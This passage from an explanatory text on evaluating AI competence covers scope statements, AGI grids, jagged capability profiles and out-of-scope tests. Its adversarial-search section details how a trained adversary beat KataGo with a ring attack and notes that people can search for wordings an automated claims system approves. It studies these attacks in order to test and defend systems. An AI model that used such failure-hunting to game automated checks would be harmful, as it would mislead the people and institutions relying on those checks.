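Zhao and colleagues argue that larger models have the same underlying problem. They trained versions of their addition model with 20 million and 100 million parameters, and retrained an existing language model with 1 billion parameters. All three learned the highest digit first. This shows that the order of learning stayed the same, but a model can learn in that order and still end up accurate. The largest of the three was also small compared with a commercial model.

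When the training examples included written working, with the sums for each column, the model still learned the thousands digit first, but it needed about 1,000 training steps instead of 60,000. For someone who cares about the final answer, the faster learning matters more than the order.

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* gives direct evidence that transformers can learn to add reliably. It traces much of their trouble with addition to losing track of where each digit is in a long number. The researchers added a signal that marks each digit's position, then trained a model for one day on numbers of up to 20 digits. The model got up to 99% of 100-digit additions right, which is about 99.99% per digit if errors in different digits are independent. It could therefore add numbers far longer than those it had trained on, but only after its designers had changed it to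 suit the task.

Zhong does not dispute the performance of recent models such as GPT-5, but he expects the defects to persist because developers still train models mainly to predict the next token. He credits the improvement so far to better data and the use of tools. His concern is reasonable, but the experiments don't settle it. Developers also train current reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and Zhao and colleagues leave its effects to future work. They also caution that their tests do not show that modern language models have the same internal mechanisms as their small ones.

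The misspelling test is more recent, but it used GPT-5-thinking-nano, a 2025 model that is the smallest in its family. These studies don't show where the competence of the largest 2026 models ends, or how quickly their performance drops beyond that point. Testing their arithmetic has also become harder, because many services let the model pass a calculation to a separate program. A correct answer to a long multiplication may then show only that the model copied the numbers accurately.

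## Writing down the scope and measuring breadth and depth

A language model that uses a separate program for multiplication has a different scope from the same model working alone, so anyone measuring its competence must first decide which of the two to test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts work. They accept that this makes some results harder to interpret. If the system can search the internet, for instance, a history quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

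### What a scope statement contains

A scope statement covers the system's tasks, inputs, conditions and users, and how reliable it has to be. With hindsight, one for MYCIN might read:

| Part | Statement for MYCIN |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Choose antibiotics for bacteria in the blood and for meningitis. Other treatment is excluded. |
| Inputs | Typed answers to the program's questions, with organisms from its list of 120 names |
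| Conditions | Someone has examined the patient and taken samples, and there is no infection at another site. |
| Users | Physicians who can recognise what else the patient needs, such as fluids |
| Required reliability | Specialists accept a stated share of its prescriptions for an ordinary month's patients, and it misses no treatable organism. |

A good scope statement is specific enough that two people sorting the same cases into "inside" and "outside" would agree on nearly all of them. "Detects pneumonia in chest X-rays" is too vague, because one reader would include images from a portable scanner and another would not. The reliability figure has to be just as specific. If a hospital called a sepsis model "60% reliable" because it catches 60% of cases, it would leave out the share of alerts that are correct, which matters most to its nurses.

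Engineers of driverless cars already write scope statements. The standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, defines a driving system's operational design domain as the conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road or traffic. A manufacturer might specify motorways with a central barrier, in daylight, without snow, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. This form suits driving because the car can check many of the conditions with a map, a clock and its sensors. But such a statement lists only conditions that somebody thought of, so one written for the sorting model would probably have missed its trouble with numbers of different lengths.

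The European Union's AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider therefore can't rely on a narrow manual if its advertisements describe broader uses. The Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a nurse might type a weight in pounds into a program that expects kilograms.

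Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

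### A system sold as general

The provider of a general-purpose language model can't list the model's tasks, but can state which languages and file types it accepts, how long an input can be, when the training data end, which tools are attached and which uses are forbidden. Morris and colleagues suggest that the documentation also give the model's performance levels on different tasks, so that a buyer can see, for example, that it is competent at short essays but weak at other tasks.

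Whoever deploys the model is responsible for writing the rest of the statement. The AI Act likewise gives a provider's duties to a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. A cholera clinic, for example, might write that the model will receive a patient's weight in kilograms and a nurse's grading of the dehydration, and will return the fluid volume from the CDC guide, with at most one error in a thousand cases. Writing the task down this precisely may also show the clinic that a calculator is enough.

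### A grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues wanted a way to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Their grid has a column for narrow systems, a column for general ones and six rows for performance:

| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software |
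| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

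In the general column, they placed the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1 and left every higher level empty.

The calculator's place at Level 0 is odd if the rows measure depth, because no person can match it at multiplying ten-digit numbers. Level 0 is defined by the type of system rather than its performance. "Simple rule-based systems" is also a broad label. MYCIN, a rule-based system, did about as well as specialists on difficult meningitis cases, so it belongs at Level 2 at least for that task.

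The general column is harder to apply. A system belongs there if it reaches the level on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, what share a system must pass and whether some are compulsory. Suppose a model is competent at 60 of 100 tasks. It is general if "most" means more than half and narrow if it means 90%. If someone splits each of the 40 failed tasks into two, the same model passes 60 of 140, or 43%.

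*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality instead of two categories, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. This avoids a sudden jump between the two categories, but someone still has to decide what counts as one task.

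The meaning of depth can change between grids too. *OS-MAP* (2025) sorts computer-using agents by three scopes of use and five levels of automation. It defines depth as how much of the work an agent does without human help, so an agent could score well by doing easy tasks. Any test may also overstate the performance users get. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people found it hard to write good prompts.

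### Ten domains and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, replaced the open list of tasks with ten domains from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. They adapted tests designed for people and gave each domain up to ten points, with 100 in total for the proficiency of a well-educated adult:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
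| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storage, so neither could learn something from a user one day and reliably recall it later. Developers partly work around this by giving the model long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of general capability. A full score of ten for mathematics covers only school subjects up to calculus, so two models could both get it even if only one could do research mathematics. These scores therefore measure breadth better than depth.

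The total depends on how the points are combined. The usual average, the arithmetic mean, adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. With each domain scored out of 100, the two can differ completely:

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in one domain, 0 in nine | 10 | 0 |
| 10 in all ten | 10 | 10 |
| 100 in nine domains, 0 in one | 90 | 0 |

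The arithmetic mean gives the same score to the first system, a perfect specialist, and the second, which is poor at everything. The geometric mean separates those two but gives the specialist the same score as the third system, which has a single gap. Both means are misleading for a buyer who needs only the specialist's one domain.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues for averages that penalise imbalance, since a general system should have no critical weakness. His geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so the mean should be 0, but he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to avoid this. A number a hundred times smaller would have cut the result to about 10, so we can learn little about GPT-5 from the 16. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to changes in scores near zero. If GPT-5's storage score rose to 30 out of 100, the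 arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 and the true geometric mean from 0 to 54.

Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of such formulas and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. He notes that GPT-5 Pro scored roughly 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to the arithmetic mean. This is weak support for his measure, because the two scores measure different things and could be close by chance.

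Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. A buyer can then ignore domains outside the scope statement. Burnell and colleagues would express each part of the profile as the percentage of a representative sample of adults that the system outperforms. This is easy to understand, but it gives a rank rather than a success rate. A system below the median may still be reliable on a task that nearly everyone gets right, while one in the 70th percentile may be wrong more often than right on a task that most people fail. Burnell and colleagues also insist that anyone deploying a system must test it on the actual work.

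### Working out a profile from each question's demands

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI system to a high jumper. A coach who knows that an athlete reliably clears any bar up to two metres can predict what will happen at three. Knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts is much less useful without knowing how high the bars were.

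To find the heights, they wrote scales for 18 capabilities, from 0 (the question doesn't need it) to 5 (few people could meet the demand). Two language models rated nearly 20,000 existing test questions on these scales. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight, because many of them nearly always occurred together.

A statistical model then estimates the capability levels that would best explain which questions a system got right. It uses the margin, which is the system's capability minus the question's demand. Leaving aside a constant that applies to all systems, a margin of 0 gives a 50% chance of success and a margin of 2 gives 88%. Most questions have several demands, and Prunty and colleagues combine the margins with a formula that gives more weight to the weakest capability. Under this formula, a system with a margin of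 3 for language and −1 for planning has a 42% chance of success. If its strength in language could make up for its weakness in planning, its average margin of 1 would give a 73% chance.

They profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. The systems averaged 59% on questions that needed factual knowledge and 46% on questions that involved keeping track of objects out of view. The estimated capabilities were much further apart, at 5.6 for factual knowledge and 0.3 for tracking hidden objects. Raw scores obscure such differences because a question about a hidden object also tests language and knowledge. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a planning level of 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best, so one model's profile can quickly become a poor guide to its successor's.

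The highest and lowest estimates need caution. None of the questions reached level 5 for any of the merged capabilities, so a knowledge level of 5.6 means that the systems met nearly every knowledge demand in the test, but gives little indication of how they would do on harder questions. The level for hidden objects was hard to separate from the levels for other capabilities. Prunty and colleagues also checked the method on 20 simulated systems and recovered their profiles well, but they had generated the simulated answers with the same formula. This shows that the method works if its assumptions hold, but whether they hold for real work has yet to be tested.

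To compare systems for a job, they asked 410 workers which capabilities mattered most and combined each system's levels in a weighted geometric mean. The resulting score ranks systems for a trial but doesn't predict how often they will succeed. They argue more broadly that a less capable system whose failures follow a pattern can be easier to deploy than a more accurate one, because people can check the cases likely to go wrong.

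### Depth measured in hours

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures depth by how long a task takes a human expert. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) explains that a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete on its own at a given success rate. The horizon depends heavily on that rate. METR estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%.

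The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on how gradually success declines as tasks get longer. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%. If the odds halve whenever the task length doubles, then making them four times better requires a task a quarter as long, so a 60-minute horizon shrinks to 15 minutes. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, and the same curve gives a horizon of about 36 seconds. That last figure isn't reliable, since it lies far from most of the data, but it shows why a scope statement needs to include a success rate before anyone can say how deep a system is.

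A 50% horizon also doesn't show which tasks fail. A model may succeed on half its attempts at each hour-long task, or it may always complete the same half of the tasks and always fail the rest. A user could rely on the second kind of model if they knew which tasks it completes. METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the strongest models had already reached.

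### Three systems side by side

| | Calculator | MYCIN | Current language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | A handful of mathematical operations | Antibiotics for two kinds of infection | Almost any task that fits into text, at very uneven levels |
| Depth | About ten digits per operation on an HP-15C | Comparable to specialists on ten difficult meningitis cases | Expert in some fields, and dependent on the success rate required |
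| Where the edge lies | At a stated number of digits, though a chain of steps can reach it sooner | At the organisms, sites and treatments in its rules | Nowhere that anyone has written down; it can shift with wording and length |
| What happens there | An error message, or a wrong number that looks normal | A request to re-enter an unknown organism, or advice that omits fluids | Usually a fluent answer, right or wrong, and sometimes a refusal |

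A system's edge is unclear when its competence comes from examples, whatever its breadth. The chest X-ray networks are no broader than MYCIN, but nobody could have listed in advance the hospitals where they would do badly. They are a counterexample to the impression the table may give that only broad systems have unclear edges.

### Whether a language model is narrow

People who count tasks tend to call language models general. Morris and colleagues describe a 2023 essay in which the AI researchers Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the leading models were already AGI. Those models could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages, handle images and learn a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that this range mattered but replied that it wasn't enough if the models weren't reliably correct. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current systems as narrower than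 well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that the number of tasks a system can do doesn't measure its intelligence, because developers can produce high skill at any number of tasks by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. He instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. Suppose two programs both sort numbers with 95% accuracy, one after ten examples and the other after 100,000. They are equally skilled, but on his account the first is more intelligent. A language model could have thousands of skills and still be narrow in that it adapts poorly to anything far from its training.

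*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to it. Chollet's distinction is useful even if that doubt is right. A clinic with a fixed form and a fixed guideline needs a system with the right skill, however it was acquired. If new diseases arrive or the guideline keeps changing, the system also needs to learn quickly.

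The two sides are closer than they seem, since Morris and colleagues also require a general system to be able to learn new skills. The answer can also change over time. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests Chollet began, rose steeply during 2026. "Narrow" is therefore a poor word for a scope statement unless the writer says which of the two is limited.

### The jagged frontier

An AI system has a *jagged profile* when it does well on some tasks but fails at others that look similar or easier to people. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) tested how well professionals cope with this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 consulting tasks, such as proposing and marketing a new product, those with access to GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated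 more than 40% higher.

Another group had to advise a company's chief executive using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. The consultants with AI could have ignored it and done as well as the others, so the drop suggests that many of them trusted it outside its competence.

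This is good evidence that skilled users can misjudge the edge, but it doesn't show how often they do, because it rests on one case that the researchers chose to make the model fail. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might solve the case, but later models are still uneven. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of language models for as many distinct ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but worse in nanoscience, a neighbouring field. The stronger models' scores also varied more from question to question, although some of that is expected because the score has no upper limit.

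Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers an explanation of why users find the edge of a system's competence so hard to locate. In his model, a system has the right answer at scattered points along a line of possible tasks and estimates the answers in between. The expected error grows with the distance from the nearest known points, so it is highest in the middle of a wide gap. Users can't see where the points are, so they can't tell how close a given task is to one.

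Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. Their average length is 5 metres, so someone who considers anything under 6 metres safe might accept the bridge. But a person crossing it spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the pylons were placed at random, the average over the crossing would be twice the average span length.

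A larger model is like a bridge with more pylons. Doubling their number cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes every part of the bridge safer, but the user still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer spans. This may be why surprising failures continue while average scores improve. Gans also shows that a system too risky to use everywhere can still be worth using if people know where the pylons are, and that people may be slow to learn their locations from experience when tasks differ in many ways.

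The bridge illustrates a mechanism and doesn't measure any real system. In the example, users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. In practice, people often ask about common subjects, for which training data are also plentiful, so a user could meet fewer errors than the average span suggests. The paradox also depends on a test that counts each span once. A test that sampled tasks as users meet them would give 6.8 metres, so a clinic could avoid the error by drawing test cases at random from its own records.

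## Building tests outside the scope

Testing a system on a random sample of a clinic's records shows how well it handles the cases the clinic already gets, but not how it would handle kinds of cases that the records lack. Testers have to find those cases elsewhere or construct them. They can take data from another real setting, change one feature of a problem, make one feature harder step by step, or train a second program to look for failures.

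### Data from another real setting

The most direct test uses labelled data from a hospital, region or year absent from the system's training data, as the Michigan study did for Epic's sepsis model. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten tests of this kind. Each example has a tag for its origin, such as the hospital or country, and the tag determines whether the example is used for training or testing. For land use in satellite images, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The researchers kept the years in between for choosing the model's settings, so that nobody would tune it on the test years.

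| Task | New setting | Comparison score | Score in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tumours in tissue images | Another hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Suggest the next class or method name in a program | Other software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Find wheat heads in photographs of fields | Other countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Identify land use, in the region with the lowest score | Later years | 48.6% | 32.3% |

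The comparison scores were obtained in two ways. For tumours and code, they come from fresh examples from the training setting, so the gap includes any difference in difficulty between the two settings. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to detect whatever images the model learned from. For wheat and land use, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the new setting, and tested both models on the same new images. The second model scored 63.3% on the wheat images, 13.7 points higher than the first, and this gap comes from the training data.

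A test on cases from a new site uses real data, so a low score is hard to dismiss. The main difficulty is labelling, because someone has to establish the right answer for each case, and the controlled comparison needs extra labelled cases for training. A new hospital may also have different patients, stains and scanners, and the score alone doesn't show which of them caused the trouble.

The choice of settings can also mislead. Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which performance fell substantially. They left out others in which the setting changed but performance fell little, including one where models had to recognise objects on roads in new locations. Their ten datasets therefore don't show how often a change of setting lowers performance.

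In a more recent counterpart, Seegmiller and Preum compared copies of a language model trained on different prompts. They drew 192 pairs of training and test sets from prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The largest losses they report occurred when the training and test prompts came from different types of user, grouped by how early they had joined and how many prompts they sent per day. A copy trained on a different group from the one it was tested on lost 88% of its comparisons with a copy trained on the same group. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones may adapt better. Even so, a buyer who hears that a specialised model works well for another company's customers should test it with their own customers.

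### Changing one feature of a problem

A perturbation test starts with a problem the system can solve, changes one feature and checks whether the system still solves it. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It replaced the numbers in a question with variables, so that one template could produce many versions solved by the same method. A model that has learned the method should do about equally well on all of them. If its accuracy falls on the new versions, its score on the published questions may have depended partly on their familiar wording and numbers.

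Templates like these take a lot of manual work. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the process. One of their examples is a question about Natalia, who sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May:

1. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, reads the question and its answer and writes a formula for the total, 48 + 48 ÷ 2. A program checks that the formula gives the published answer, 72.
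2. The model lists which quantities can change and within what limits. The number of friends, for instance, has to stay a whole number.
3. The model proposes new values, such as 30 friends and a fifth instead of a half. The program puts them into the same formula and gets 30 + 30 ÷ 5 = 36.
4. The model lists the exact phrases to replace, and the program replaces them. "Half as many" has to become "a fifth as many", because "5 clips" would be a different problem.
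5. A final check discards any question that still contains an old number or whose text obviously doesn't match the new answer.

The researchers applied this to questions that GPT-OSS had already answered correctly. Only 732 of the 1,885 GSM8K questions (39%) survived all the checks, because a long story often mentions the same quantity in several places. More than 93% survived in MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter and more regular problems. Three openly downloadable models then answered the changed questions without a calculator or other tools:

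| Model | Original GSM8K | Changed GSM8K | Changed MAWPS | Changed MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |

Barker and colleagues report falls on GSM8K of 25.8, 19.4 and 12.2 points, measured from a baseline of 100%. That baseline is correct only for GPT-OSS, since the other two models had not answered all the original questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 2.4 points lower on the changed questions than on the full original set. Its actual fall was probably larger than 2.4 points, because questions that GPT-OSS can solve are likely to be easier than average, but it can't have been more than 19.4 points.

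Even GPT-OSS's 12-point fall may overstate the effect of the new numbers. If its errors on the original questions were random slips, it would have got only about 94% of the same questions right on a second attempt, and the new numbers would account for about 6 of the 12 points. If it always makes the same mistakes, they account for all 12. Asking the original questions a second time would have separated the two explanations. In the other two sets, the selection had removed so many of the difficult questions that all three models scored higher on the changed questions than on the full original sets.

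A perturbation test can show which feature a system's success depends on, and it takes less work than getting new labels from experts. Each changed MAWPS question took about 17 seconds to generate on a server and about a minute on a smaller machine. However, the test can count a faulty question as a failure of the system. Automatic checks can miss a subtle inconsistency in the question's story, and Barker and colleagues add that a cut-off or badly formatted answer may count as an arithmetic error.

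Tests can change more than the numbers in a question. Barker and colleagues list other changes that they did not test, such as rewording the question, converting a unit or adding an irrelevant fact. None of these three should change the quantity in the answer. In the cholera clinic, a patient needs the same volume of fluid whether their weight is given as 60 kilograms or 60,000 grams. A system that handles new numbers correctly may still fail when the unit changes, so each type of change needs its own test.

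### Making one feature steadily harder

In a graded series, the tester increases one feature in steps and keeps everything else as constant as possible. The feature might be the number of digits in a multiplication or the share of misspelt words. Plotting accuracy at each step shows where it starts to fall and how steeply. Suppose two systems each attempt 100 multiplications at five lengths:

| Digits in each number | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
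|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% | 97% | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| System B | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

Both average 70%. A has the plateau and steep fall that Lenat and Feigenbaum described, while B declines gently from the start. A is the better choice for anyone whose numbers never exceed six digits, as long as something keeps longer numbers from reaching it.

Testers can save effort by starting with widely spaced steps and then testing between the two where accuracy drops. If accuracy is high for documents of 100 words and low at 200, they try 150, then 125 or 175. Five rounds of halving narrow the drop to a range of about three words. This works only if accuracy keeps falling as the feature increases. The sorting model that failed on 15, 4, 5303 and 920 might have passed a series that lengthened all four numbers together, because it struggled with numbers of different lengths.

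A series of progressively harder problems is easy to build when a program can generate both the problems and the answers. It is much harder with X-rays because nobody can make a patient's pneumonia slightly fainter, so experts would have to grade existing images by difficulty. When a series is misleading, it is usually because a second feature changes along with the first, as when word problems with more clauses also have larger numbers.

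Records that carry dates can be split by time. Seegmiller and Preum trained models on prompts up to a given month and tested them on later months, and the losses grew over time. In one case, a model trained on months 0 to 3 was tested on prompts from month 7. It lost 53% of its comparisons with a copy trained on data up to month 7, and tied 15%. A hospital with several years of labelled records could build the same kind of test series without collecting new cases.

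### Searching for a failure

In adversarial search, the tester uses a second program to find inputs on which the system fails. The best-documented case comes from Go, a board game in which players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It examines possible continuations before each move, and when it examines about 4,000 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

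Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which didn't require access to the network's weights. An untrained program would almost never beat KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

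The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game stops when both players pass, and this adversary reached positions in which KataGo passed while behind on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. When the researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

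The researchers repeated the training against this repaired version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and got an adversary with a different method. Its moves lead KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often corrected this only one move before it lost the ring, so the estimate would have given a user no useful warning.

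The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness. People can exploit that weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the ring attack against several other leading Go programs.

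### The defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against an updated network that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The other used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. The game archive *Adversarial policies in Go* gives one more result for the December 2023 version at the higher setting.

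| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More ring training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Positions from newer attacks added (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
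| The same, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

A failed search for weaknesses shows only that one method, with one budget, found none. Someone who had run only the attack behind the 4% result would have concluded that the nine-round defence was nearly secure at 4,096 positions per move, yet the other attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Three of the intermediate networks from the nine rounds also looked fairly robust until the final attacker beat them all. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had become stuck in training.

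KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness arises because a convolutional network judges whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that doesn't extend to large rings. Transformers can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the one tested had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn about rings. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would overcome the weakness.

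*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs recognises rings better. However, it tested the network's resistance in 720 games against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that a fixed attack is easy to defend against, so an attacker trained against the new network would be a harder test. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, KataGo now has transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often, but this claim is about ordinary play. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether a new attack would beat the current networks.

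Adversarial search can find failures that no sample of ordinary cases would contain, but it can take a lot of computing. The ring adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days across many machines, and the attacks in the nine-round defence used 18 times as much computing as the training against them.

### When nobody is searching

Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before their study. A failure this rare hardly matters to someone who uses the program to review their own games. The adversary's 97% win rate does not measure how often KataGo misjudges a position in a normal game.

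The same reasoning is unsafe when someone gains from an error. A person who submits insurance claims can try many wordings and keep the ones that an automated system approves. They may not even need to search if someone else has already found wordings that work. Finding the ring attack took months of computing, but copying it only required studying some recorded games.

People can also search for a model's errors without meaning to. If a laboratory uses a model to score a million molecules and tests only the top ten, it selects for high scores, including those that are high because the model is wrong. Heavy use also exposes rare failures. A failure that affects one input in 100,000 will occur about ten times a day in a service that answers a million questions daily.

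How much a failure found by search matters depends on who supplies the inputs. A nurse entering a patient's weight has no reason to look for a number that produces the wrong dose, so the clinic should first fix the failures found in its own records. A company that screens claims should treat a successful attack as a reason not to rely on the system alone.

### One hundred problems in five variants

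Suppose the clinic wants to know whether a language model can handle the word problems its staff will enter. A tester collects 100 of them and prepares five versions of each: the original, one with new numbers, one reworded, one with a converted unit and one with an irrelevant fact. If the clinic automates the number changes and the same low share passes checking as for GSM8K, the tester would need to start with about 260 problems to end up with 100.

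The model gets 90 of the 100 problems right in each variant, so its accuracy is 90%. Its consistency is the share of problems it solves in all five variants, and this depends on how the 50 wrong answers are distributed:

| Wrong answers | Problems solved in all five variants |
|---|---|
| The same ten problems fail every time | 90 |
| Failures are independent | About 59 (100 × 0.9⁵) |
| Every wrong answer is on a different problem | 50 |

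Someone who acts on a single answer needs to know the accuracy. If their problem is typical of the test, the chance of a right answer is 90% in every row. A nurse who repeats the same calculation for many patients needs to know the consistency, because a method that works on only some variants will eventually give a wrong dose.

The same distinction applies to groups of people. When Koh and colleagues tested a model that predicts star ratings from product reviews, its average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the reviewer at the 10th percentile it was only 53.8%. A company that looked only at the average would not know that the model worked much worse for some customers.

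The consistency figure also shows whether the clinic can avoid the errors. If 90 problems pass in all five variants, the other ten account for every failure, and the clinic can keep those types of problem away from the model. If about 59 pass, the failures look random. If they are independent, a problem that the model has solved five times still has a 10% chance of failing in a sixth variant, so the clinic would have to check every answer.

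## Judging whether a lower score shows brittleness

Suppose the clinic's model solves 92% of 200 ordinary problems but 84% of 200 problems from just beyond its scope. The 8-point drop could mean that the model is brittle. But it could also come from chance, harder problems, a faulty test, the software around the model, or a first score that was too high. Chance is the quickest explanation to check because the calculation needs only the scores and the number of problems.

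### Chance

Each score is an estimate of how the model would do on all problems of that kind. The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would differ from one random set of problems to the next, is p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the score and n is the number of problems. For two independent sets, the variances add up:

1. For the ordinary problems, 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200 = 0.000368.
2. For the new problems, 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 200 = 0.000672.
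3. The total is 0.00104. Its square root, the standard error of the fall, is 0.032, or 3.2 points.
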